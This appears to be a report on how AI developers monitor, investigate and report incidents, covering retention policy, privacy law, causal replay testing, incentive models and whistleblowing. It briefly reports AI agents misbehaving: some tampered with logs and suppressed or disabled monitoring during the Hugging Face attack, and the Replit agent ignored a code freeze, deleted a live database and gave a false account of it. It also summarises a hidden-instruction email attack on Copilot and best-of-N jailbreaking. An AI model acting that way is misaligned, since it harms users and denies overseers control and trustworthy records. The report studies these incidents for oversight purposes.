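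A developer could keep a running count as the system produces answers, without storing any text, but it would have to decide in February what to count. It could also compare the old and new models on the same questions, which would probably show the effect of the March update, but it could not recreate months of customers' notes and messages.

### New terms for the most capable models

In 2026 Anthropic decided that zero data retention was too risky for its strongest models. From 9 June it required customers to accept 30-day retention to use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One example is "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards.

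By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can see them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's agent platform, the cloud provider holds the retained data instead of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the company has since extended the policy to newer versions, most recently on 9 November.

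Other companies have also changed their terms. For outside companies' models that it designates "Advanced AI", Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. OpenAI may withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers, with written notice, when it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it.

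Many regulated businesses found the new retention rules hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that the company planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. Under this arrangement, automated systems analyse recent activity across sessions and accounts, but the customer can keep the data in its own cloud storage. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff review them. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications.

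OpenAI announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more. The system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero retention (The Next Web, *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*).

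Both systems should help against attacks that an individual spreads over many sessions. They seem less useful for finding gradual changes in an assistant's ordinary behaviour. Anthropic's looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials. OpenAI also gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. Neither company mentions anything like an assistant that gradually leaves out medical advice.

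An alert may also contain too little information for the developer to act on. If OpenAI learns that a customer's system triggered a severe alert but not what the model did, it may be unable to judge whether the model caused harm. The customer then controls much of the evidence needed for a useful incident report.

### Does privacy law forbid monitoring?

The data minimisation rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for a company's purpose. The regulation's storage limitation rule requires the company to delete the data, or make it impossible to identify people from it, once that purpose no longer requires identifying them. Neither rule bans monitoring or sets a fixed retention period, but keeping prompts for 30 days to detect attacks is much easier to justify than keeping every conversation for ten years in case it proves useful.

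The company also needs a legal basis under the GDPR for monitoring conversations. The provider of a high-risk system can rely on its duty under the AI Act to monitor the system. The developer of an ordinary chatbot would more likely rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the interests of users. Health information needs a further justification, which could be the hardest condition for a pharmacy assistant to meet. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, but conversations are difficult to anonymise because people describe their lives in them.

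With an API, the developer is usually the customer's *processor*, meaning it handles personal data on the customer's instructions. It can't simply decide to search the pharmacy chain's conversations for its own purposes. The two companies can agree on monitoring in their contract, provided the chain has a legal basis for it.

Article 72 of the AI Act, which sets out the monitoring duty, refers to data that deployers "may" provide, so it doesn't give providers a general right to demand deployers' records. The duty also excludes sensitive operational data from law enforcement deployers. A provider may therefore know least about its system in police work, where a mistake could deprive someone of their liberty. But the exclusion doesn't prohibit the police from sharing such data.

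Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers' records could therefore go back much further than the developer's, though a log of events need not contain whole conversations.

Business customers often have stricter duties than the GDPR imposes. In describing its talks with customers, Anthropic mentions rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. A company that lets another firm hold its data may also have to notify its own customers and change their contracts. These duties mostly bind the business customer, but they also affect the developer, because a bank that can't accept the developer's terms can buy a different model.

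Even with medical records, US law can allow a developer to keep data under certain conditions. Anthropic tells organisations that handle protected health information that they don't need zero data retention if they use its arrangement for complying with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. That arrangement relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and does not require immediate deletion.

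Privacy law therefore seems to set conditions on monitoring more than it forbids it. Commercial pressure may limit monitoring more. Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule in June. By autumn, after working with more than 100 customers on an alternative, it had offered some customers a way to avoid the rule.

### Studying conversations without reading them

Developers can learn a good deal from conversations without having staff read them. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in a paper in December 2024, works in four main steps:

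1. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other private details.
2. Software groups summaries that have similar meanings.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group. The system drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a further check looks for private details that remain.
4. Analysts study the groups and their sizes instead of the original conversations.

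In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. Their individual conversations did not look like violations, so the evidence came from the pattern across accounts.

A similar method might have caught part of the pharmacy problem. If hundreds of customers began complaining that temporary doses had become permanent, their conversations could form a visible group, even if no analyst had predicted the fault. But the system drops small groups to protect privacy, so one customer's false note would almost certainly disappear, and with it the first case of a new failure.

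The missing advice to see a pharmacist would be harder to find, because a summary of what customers asked would not show what the answers left out. The developer could have the model check each answer for that advice and record the monthly percentage that included it. Keeping the percentages after deleting the conversations would partly solve the problem of short retention, but the developer would again have to decide what to check for before the conversations were deleted.

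Clio also can analyse only conversations the developer has access to. When Anthropic introduced it, the company excluded organisations with zero-retention agreements. Clio cannot cover private copies of open models either.

### The case against keeping more

Privacy advocates have good reasons to oppose longer retention. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts, and a hacker could steal any stored conversation or a court could demand it. A developer can also find new uses for data that it first collected for safety.

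The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI showed that a deletion policy cannot fully protect users. In May 2025 a US court ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. The order overrode the 30-day deletion OpenAI normally promises, but did not affect API customers with zero retention, whose conversations the company had not stored.

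More monitoring could also make people less safe if it discourages them from asking for help. Someone who fears that a stranger will read their messages may not mention self-harm. Google (2026) tells Gemini users that human reviewers may help protect them and the public even when they have turned off the setting that saves their activity. This may be reasonable for safety, but many users probably wouldn't expect it.

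Limits on access can make faults harder to investigate, as Anthropic's privacy controls did for engineers working on Claude in 2025. But retaining more data only helps if someone acts on it. If the Raine family's complaint is right about the messages that OpenAI's systems flagged, the company already had the information it needed, and keeping it longer would not have helped their son.

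## Can harmful behaviour be traced to its cause?

Incident records show what happened, but somebody still has to work out which part of the system was at fault. In the pharmacy case, the wrong order could have come from the developer's March update, the customer's stored note, or the chain's own instructions and ordering tool. Each cause needs a different correction. The developer would have to withdraw a bad update for all its customers. Whoever runs the memory would have to delete a false note and look for others like it, and only the chain could rewrite its instructions.

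A wrong diagnosis can leave the fault in place. If the problem is that the updated model acts on notes without checking them, clearing the notes will help for a few weeks, until the assistant has written new ones. The cause also determines who else needs a warning. A hospital that uses the same model should be told about a bad update, but a fault in the chain's own instructions wouldn't affect it.

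Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of incidents into three kinds, drawing on methods for investigating human error. System factors are the fixed parts of a product, such as its training data, the developer's standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use and include the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term does not imply that an agent thinks like a person.

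Cognitive errors result from the other two kinds of factor, so an investigator who stops at "the assistant misunderstood the note" may have described the failure accurately but still doesn't know what to change.

### The records an investigation needs

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs of the inputs and outputs of each part of an agent, system documentation with a change log, and details of the system's tools. Their list has no separate entry for long-term memory. A full log of the model's inputs would include any notes the model received that day, but not when the assistant wrote them or which conversation they came from. The table adds memory and the servers that ran the model to their list.

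| Record | Why it matters | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and log of changes | An update may have come shortly before the harm | Developer |
| Standing instructions | A few lines can change behaviour, as xAI's altered instructions for Grok did | Developer and integrator, each for its own |
| Memory contents at the time, with the date and source of each note | The assistant may have rewritten the note since | Developer in its own app, often the integrator elsewhere |
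| Conversation and other text the model received | Investigators need it to rerun the event | Integrator, and the developer until its retention period ends |
| Tool calls, the tools' replies and the state of each tool | They show what the assistant did and what information it had | Integrator or the tool's operator |
| Settings, such as temperature and random seed | They affect how much answers vary | Integrator and developer |
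| The model's written reasoning | It may contain a false assumption or a bad plan | Developer, and sometimes the integrator |
| Servers and hardware used | The same model can behave differently on a faulty server | Developer or cloud company |

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and the seed is the number that starts the random process.

In the pharmacy case, neither company could complete this list alone, because the chain has the notes and orders and the developer has the change log. Ezell and colleagues found no dedicated, secure infrastructure for sharing such sensitive data between organisations. They propose that incident reports include the model version, non-sensitive settings and basic facts about tools, and that investigators receive the more sensitive records on request.

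Outsiders have much less evidence. In 2025 researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could infer from public information that Copilot's filters had failed to stop the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, they would have needed the activity logs and the model's reasoning.

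Even complete records can be misleading, because a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. Agents can also tamper with logs, as some did during the Hugging Face attack, so investigators would want a copy that the agent could not alter.

### Replaying the event

With good enough records, investigators can run the event again. They first restore the system as it was at the time, with the same model, instructions, notes and settings, but replace the real tools with simulated ones so that no replay orders real tablets. They then repeat the request many times and count the harmful outcomes. Next, they switch one factor back to its earlier state and run the same test again. Al-Tawaha and colleagues isolated the effect of memory in a similar way.

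Suppose investigators of the pharmacy case test three factors: the March update, the stored note and the chain's instruction to settle questions in the chat. The ordering tool is available in every run, and a run counts as harmful if the assistant orders the wrong dose. Switching the chain's instruction on or off makes no difference, so the investigators can rule it out. The other two factors give these rates of harmful runs.

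| Model | Stored note | Harmful orders per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Old | No | 2 |
| New | No | 3 |
| Old | Yes | 4 |
| New | Yes | 40 |

The transcripts suggest why. When the old model read the note, it usually ended its answer by asking the customer to confirm the dose. The new model gives shorter answers that leave out this question, but without the note it rarely has a wrong dose to act on.

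How much of the problem investigators attribute to each factor depends on their starting point. If they begin with the old system and add one factor, the new model adds 1 harmful order and the note adds 2, so both look almost harmless. If they begin with the system as it was in June and remove one factor, removing the note prevents 37 harmful orders and restoring the old model prevents 36. Each factor then seems to explain nearly all the harm, and the two figures add up to 73, although there were only 40 harmful orders.

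The combination produces most of the harm. Its effect, beyond what the two factors do separately, is

$$40 - 3 - 4 + 2 = 35.$$

Of the 38 extra harmful orders per 1,000 runs, the new model alone adds 1, the note alone adds 2, and the other 35 occur only when both are present.

Attributing the harm to the most recent change doesn't solve this, because the answer depends on the order of the changes. The note came after the update, so the note would be blamed. If the developer had switched on memory first and shipped the update later, the update would be blamed, although the finished system would be identical.

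The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids the problem of order by averaging each factor's effect over every sequence in which the factors could be added. It assigns 18.5 of the extra harmful orders to the new model and 19.5 to the note. That might be a fair way for two companies to split a bill, but it describes the cause poorly, because neither factor alone produces nearly that many extra harmful orders.

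The companies can correct the fault without settling on one cause. Deleting the note or restoring the old model prevents at least nine in ten of the harmful orders, but restoring the model also protects other customers with similar notes. Better still, the developer could keep the shorter answers and bring back the question about the dose.

### Random outputs and missing notes

A single replay proves very little, because the assistant gets the order right 96 per cent of the time even with both factors present. An investigator would have to repeat the request 74 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful order.

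Small differences are much harder to establish. Investigators would need roughly 39,000 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a rate of 3 per 1,000 from a rate of 2 per 1,000, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With only 1,000 runs of each, they could be confident that the combination was dangerous, but not that the new model alone was worse than the old one.

The number of versions to test also grows quickly. If a system has changed in $k$ ways that investigators can switch on or off, there are $2^k$ versions. The pharmacy assistant changed in five ways between February and June, which makes 32 versions and 32,000 runs at 1,000 runs per version. Some of these versions might not exist. The chain fine-tuned the updated model in June, so to separate the effect of the update from that of the fine-tuning, someone would have to fine-tune the January model on the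 same conversations.

Missing memory records are a more serious problem, because extra runs can't replace them. Suppose the customer complains and the assistant corrects its note to one tablet a day. This routine correction erases the evidence of the original error, without anyone trying to hide it. Investigators who replay the event with the corrected note find about 3 harmful orders per 1,000, compared with 2 for the old model. They might reasonably conclude that the system works and the customer made a mistake.

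Even if the false note survives, the April conversation behind it may have been deleted under the retention limits described earlier. Investigators could then show that the note contributed to the order, but not whether the customer misspoke or the assistant dropped the words "for this week only". Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent has riskier tools, such as accounts for buying things online, even if nobody has reported a problem. This would clearly apply to an assistant that orders medicines.

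### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic took weeks to separate three faults that degraded Claude in 2025, even though it had far better access to the system than most investigators would. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests.

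Changes on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults. One occasionally made Claude produce the wrong characters, such as Thai words in an English answer. The other sometimes dropped the most likely next word from consideration. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the original fault much worse. At its peak two days later, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

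Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation and did not investigate until late that month. On 9 September it announced that it had found and resolved two issues, according to a copy of its status log in IsDown's *Model output quality* (2025). On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, it found that the second issue also affected another model, and then announced that it had identified the root causes (Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025)). The last part of the routing fix reached Amazon's cloud service on 18 September.

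The faults were hard to separate because each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. The fault that dropped words was especially inconsistent. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. They could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Like the invented example, this fault needed two conditions. The software that prepares Claude to run on Google's chips already had a bug, but a workaround from December 2024 had been accidentally hiding it. In August engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

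Anthropic's privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The company says this kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the faults, but does not estimate how long this delayed the investigation. It also blames its tests, which failed to detect the decline, and its failure to connect the surge in complaints with the traffic change of 29 August. Fuller access would probably have helped, but the company also had these other weaknesses to fix.

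All three faults were in the infrastructure that runs Claude, so someone reading an incident report that gave only the model's name and version might have concluded that nothing had changed. An integrator would have been even worse off, because it would have seen the strange answers without knowing which server produced them.

### Replit's deleted database

In other cases, the integrator's setup matters most. In *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, Nolan (2025) reported that an agent from Replit, a platform for building software, had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had been building an app with the agent for nine days.

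The agent's explanation was that it had "panicked", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible but false account of its behaviour. Its claim that the deletion was irreversible conflicted with Replit's documentation, which described a way to roll back database changes (The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*). Replit recovered the data, according to a Fast Company report quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. But OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in its automated news monitor, refers to permanent data loss. Researchers who rely on public databases may therefore start looking for a cause with the basic facts wrong.

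Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live production database, and that this "should never be possible". SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) lists the fixes he announced, including separating the development and production databases and improving rollback.

The agent's failure to obey the freeze was also a cause, since the data would otherwise have survived. But changing the setup was a better fix, because separate databases limit the damage from any agent that ignores an order, whichever model it runs on. Someone looking only at the model's output might have seen an ordinary database command and no sign that the database was live.

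### Causes in the official reports

The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), includes a question about "likely causality" in its description of the incident. Providers give only preliminary findings at first and explain possible root causes in the final report. This order is sensible because a replay test could easily take longer than the reporting deadline allows.

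The form suits a machine better than an assistant that changes through use. It has fields for serial number, batch number, software version and firmware version, but none for standing instructions, memory, tool calls or settings. A provider could describe these in the free-text boxes, but authorities would then find it hard to compare reports. The form does include a question about whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment since the incident and still considers it adequate, which is very useful for a changing system.

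The Code of Practice requires more from developers of models with systemic risk. According to act legal, the first report must describe the chain of events and the evidence that the model was involved. The developer must later add a root cause analysis that covers the harmful outputs, the inputs used and any safeguards that failed. Commenting on an earlier draft of the Code, Ezell and colleagues said the EU had not explained how to conduct such an analysis or what information to base it on. Developers must also keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but they may already have deleted the relevant conversations before anyone noticed the incident.

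Developers do not have to state the cause in California's short report. Yet the cause can affect whether an event is reportable, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" (California Legislature). In a catastrophic version of the invented case, a developer could argue that its new model did almost no harm without the integrator's memory software, and the state could reply that the same was true of the memory software without the new model.

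The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires a provider to report a serious incident once a link between the AI system and the incident is reasonably likely, even if the provider does not know which part of the system was responsible. In the invented case, the jump from 2 to 40 harmful orders would probably be enough to require a report, even before anyone had separated the model's effect from the note's.

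The draft form also makes early reporting less risky. A provider can later classify the incident as non-reportable in a final report, and submitting the form does not mean concluding that the AI system caused the harm. The provider must give both the date it detected the incident and the date it realised it was reportable, so an authority could see if the company had spent months deciding. Under the state laws, a reasonable belief is clearly enough in New York and Illinois, but not in California.

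A company may have to tell the authorities before altering a high-risk system, even to make a quick correction. The European Commission's draft guidance lists software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files as changes that might require this. A company that finds a false note in an assistant's memory will want to delete it at once, and can do so safely if it first saves a dated copy of the whole memory. It has to save the copy quickly, because the assistant may overwrite the note the next time the customer uses it.

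## Do developers have reason to look for incidents and report them?

A developer decides whether to look for incidents and whether to report the ones it finds. For example, it may never check its assistant's memory for dangerous notes. If it does find one, it can save a copy and tell the authorities, or delete the note and tell nobody. The same rule can affect these decisions differently. A bigger fine for hiding an incident makes reporting more attractive but can make looking less attractive.

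### The cost of reporting and the cost of silence

Reporting an incident invites questions from authorities, may prompt lawsuits and can drive customers away. Call the total cost $R$. A developer that stays silent pays nothing unless somebody finds out, which happens with probability $q$. It then faces the same scrutiny, the penalty $P$ for not reporting, and an extra cost $C$ for having concealed the incident, such as lost trust or a fraud claim. On cost alone, the developer should report only if

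$$R < q(R + P + C).$$

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million, and there is a 25 per cent chance that the incident comes out anyway. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million. If concealment adds no other cost, a developer that stays silent has a 25 per cent chance of losing $21 million, for an average loss of $5.25 million. Reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of exposure were above 95 per cent, or if the penalty and the added cost of concealment together came to more than $60 million.

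The figures are invented, but SB 53's penalty is small on any plausible assumptions. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold above which SB 53 treats a developer as large, takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than an hour.

### Why it can pay not to look

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that discovers nothing cannot miss it. If monitoring costs $2 million a year and has a 10 per cent chance of finding an incident like the one above, a developer that looks and reports honestly expects to pay $4 million a year, which is $2 million for monitoring plus a 10 per cent chance of paying $20 million. A developer that doesn't look expects to pay only $0.5 million, for incidents that other people expose.

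A higher penalty for hiding incidents doesn't close this gap, and it gives an unscrupulous developer more reason not to look. With a $1 million penalty, the developer could look for incidents, hide what it found and expect to pay about $2.5 million a year. If the penalty were $100 million, hiding would be too expensive, so looking would cost the full $4 million.

This leaves out the main reason companies monitor their products, which is that catching a fault early saves money. In the example, monitoring pays for itself if early detection saves the developer more than $35 million per incident. A cyberattack on another company might well cost the developer that much. A chatbot that gradually stops telling people to see a pharmacist probably wouldn't, because most of the harm falls on its users.

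A duty to monitor can remove the reward for not looking, because a developer that fails to monitor breaks the law even if it never discovers an incident. But the expected penalty has to exceed the $3.5 million the developer saves by not looking. A single $1 million fine would be too small even if it were certain. If the fine were 3 per cent of $10 billion in revenue, or $300 million, a chance of just over 1 per cent a year of getting caught would be enough.

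EU law requires developers of some AI systems and models to look for incidents, but SB 53 does not. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* also identifies this gap.

A developer could comply with such a duty and still look in the wrong places. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI omitted this monitoring to avoid reporting, and cost or haste would explain the omission just as well.

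Developers and authorities can also disagree about when a discovery happened. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI's staff had found the stolen credentials themselves, and had seen agents misusing a server weeks earlier. If the attack had been reportable, a lawyer could have argued for several deadlines.

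US courts sometimes treat a company that deliberately avoids learning a fact as if it knew that fact. This rule might apply to a manager who told staff to stop reading alerts, but it would be harder to use against a company that had never set up the alerts.

### Pressure to disclose

Concealing an incident can hurt a company far more than the resulting fine. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the federal road safety regulator. The regulator later fined it $1.5 million, and Cruise paid another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. But California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, partly for misrepresenting safety information, and General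 Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. General Motors had other reasons to stop, including the expense, but the loss of trust hurt Cruise more than the fines did.

Some incidents are much more likely to be exposed than others. Victims and outside researchers exposed several of the agent incidents of 2026, but a harmful private conversation may come out only if a relative opens the chat history. Developers therefore have more reason to report incidents that other people would find anyway than those that would otherwise stay hidden.

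Developers may also report incidents because they want to shape regulation. A company that discloses its own failures has more credibility when it asks for new rules, as OpenAI did in asking California to strengthen SB 53. Rules that also bind its competitors make disclosure less of a commercial disadvantage. A company can also cite its published reports in its defence, as OpenAI did when it responded to California's lawsuit, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

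The same lawsuit shows how a company's disclosures can be used against it. The complaint cites OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites OpenAI research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The public benefits when companies publish findings like these, but a competitor's lawyer might reasonably conclude that not publishing is safer. The state could answer that it also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, so staying silent would not have prevented the lawsuit.

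### How candid were developers in 2026?

OpenAI's announcement of its part in the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence of candour, because the victim had already disclosed the attack and was looking for the culprit. Anthropic's disclosure of its three breaches and OpenAI's notice to Australia are better evidence, because no outsider is known to have exposed those incidents first. But both came months after the events, and nobody can count the incidents that companies have kept to themselves. California says OpenAI has admitted more than 80 losses of control, which suggests that the public record is incomplete.

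Companies can also choose which questions outsiders may answer. OpenAI's limits on METR's investigation excluded decisions by the company's staff, which are the most likely source of legal liability for the company.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies are obeying the law. At California's hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. If no reportable incident has occurred, companies that comply fully would file no reports, and neither would companies that ignore the reporting requirement.

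### Under-reporting in medicine and transport

Medicine has the best evidence on how much goes unreported. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of side effects reported with estimates of how many had occurred. In the median study, 94 per cent went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent. The median was still 85 per cent in studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs.

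The review suggests that severity alone doesn't ensure reporting, but its figures don't predict how often AI developers will fail to report. Many of the missing reports should have come from busy doctors who were unsure whether the drug was to blame and often had no legal duty to report. A frontier developer has lawyers, a legal duty and far fewer events to report, but it has more to lose from each report.

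Even when someone reports an AI failure, the regulator may not recognise it as one. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports to the US medical regulator about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 of the reports (25 per cent) described a problem that might involve the AI, and that another 148 (34 per cent) contained too little information to tell. The study did not estimate how many problems went unreported.

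Crash reports show how monitoring can make a careful company look dangerous. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Its first summary, in June 2022, covered about ten months and counted 392 crashes, of which Tesla reported 273 and Honda 90. The regulator warned against using these totals to compare manufacturers. Tesla's cars send crash data back to the company, while some other carmakers depended more on complaints from customers. The totals also did not account for the number of cars or the distance driven. Tesla's systems may or may not have been more dangerous, but a company that collected less data would have known of fewer crashes to report.

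### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police. It confirmed the ban after the Wall Street Journal reported it, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

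O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the user's account in June 2025, and human reviewers then examined it. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its rules but did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for going to the police. After the attack, the company discovered that the user had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. O'Leary adds that OpenAI has since loosened its criteria and would refer the first account to the police if it found that account today.

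British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco federal court on 21 September. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* lists claims of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and supplying a defective product. The province wants compensation, including for a new school, and says one phone call to the police could have prevented the attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the complaint says that the reviewers thought the shooter posed a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but that OpenAI's leaders declined. The company's privacy policy for users in Canada allowed it to share data with authorities to protect the public but did not commit it to doing so.

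By November there were 41 lawsuits over the attack, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all of them. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). California law requires psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient threatens, and Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, compares the company to a psychotherapist. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

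OpenAI says none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI wants the full chat history to stay sealed and says releasing it could harm the police investigation. The province and the school district propose blacking out only the sensitive parts. On 17 December, the judge is due to hear a separate request from the Wall Street Journal's publisher to open the records. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company is challenging that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

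Telling the police about a dangerous user is different from telling a regulator about a faulty system. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's incident rules would have required a report in June 2025, when nobody had been hurt. But the case shows the same incentives. OpenAI reviewed the account, and its reviewers' findings are now among the strongest evidence against the company. If it had never reviewed the account, the plaintiffs would have had to argue that it should have, which is harder to prove.

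The courts could give developers less reason to look for incidents or to report them. If a company is liable only for what its staff knew, it has a reason to review fewer accounts or to write less down. If it has no duty to warn anyone, it has little legal reason to pass on what it finds. A duty to take reasonable care in detecting and responding to threats would avoid both problems, but a cautious company might then refer many harmless people to the police. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues instead for greater openness about how companies handle such cases. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, is more concerned that the law doesn't specify what AI companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour.

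### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can reveal that a developer hid an incident or chose not to look for one. SB 53 protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a developer has broken the law, for example by failing to report a critical safety incident, and tells the authorities. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this a major success. SB 53 also protects a smaller group of employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Large developers must give this group an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates to whoever uses it.

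The protection is weak because it depends on the Act's narrow definitions. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI had seen agents passing notes on a server before the Hugging Face attack and told the state. According to California, the attack was not reportable, so failing to report its warning signs broke no reporting duty. To be protected, the engineer would have needed evidence that OpenAI had broken another rule, such as its own safety framework, or reasonable cause to believe that the notes pointed to a catastrophic risk. The institute says a danger to 49 people would apparently not be enough, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to a single person.

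SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors and outside evaluators, even though developers often hire them to test models. A developer could cut off access for an evaluator that displeased it, which is probably the most effective punishment available. The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. The employee can also sue for damages, and the employer must then prove that it had another reason for its actions. A large company is likely to worry more about such a lawsuit than about the fine.

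California also alleges that OpenAI discouraged its employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS. No court has tested this allegation, but if it is true, legal protection for people who speak up may not have been enough.

### What would change a developer's choice?

The table shows the earlier example under several remedies, with expected costs in millions of dollars. The last two columns are yearly figures and exclude any savings the developer makes by catching faults early.

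| Rule | Report a known incident | Hide it | Monitor and report | Don't monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of $1 million, as in SB 53 | 20 | 5.25 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Confidentiality halves the cost of reporting | 10 | 5.25 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 3% of $10 billion revenue | 20 | 80 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Independent access raises the chance of exposure to 75% | 20 | 15.75 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Confidentiality and independent access together | 10 | 15.75 | 3 | 1.5 |

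In this example, a penalty scaled to revenue has by far the largest effect on whether a developer reports what it knows. Neither confidentiality nor independent access is enough on its own, but they work together because confidentiality makes reporting cheaper and independent access makes hiding riskier. Not monitoring is the cheapest option in every row, so each remedy would also need a duty to monitor.

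The authority could keep a report confidential and still send other companies that use the same model a technical warning that doesn't name the developer. California's incident reports are already confidential, but other state agencies may see them, so a developer might still worry that its report will reach the Attorney General.

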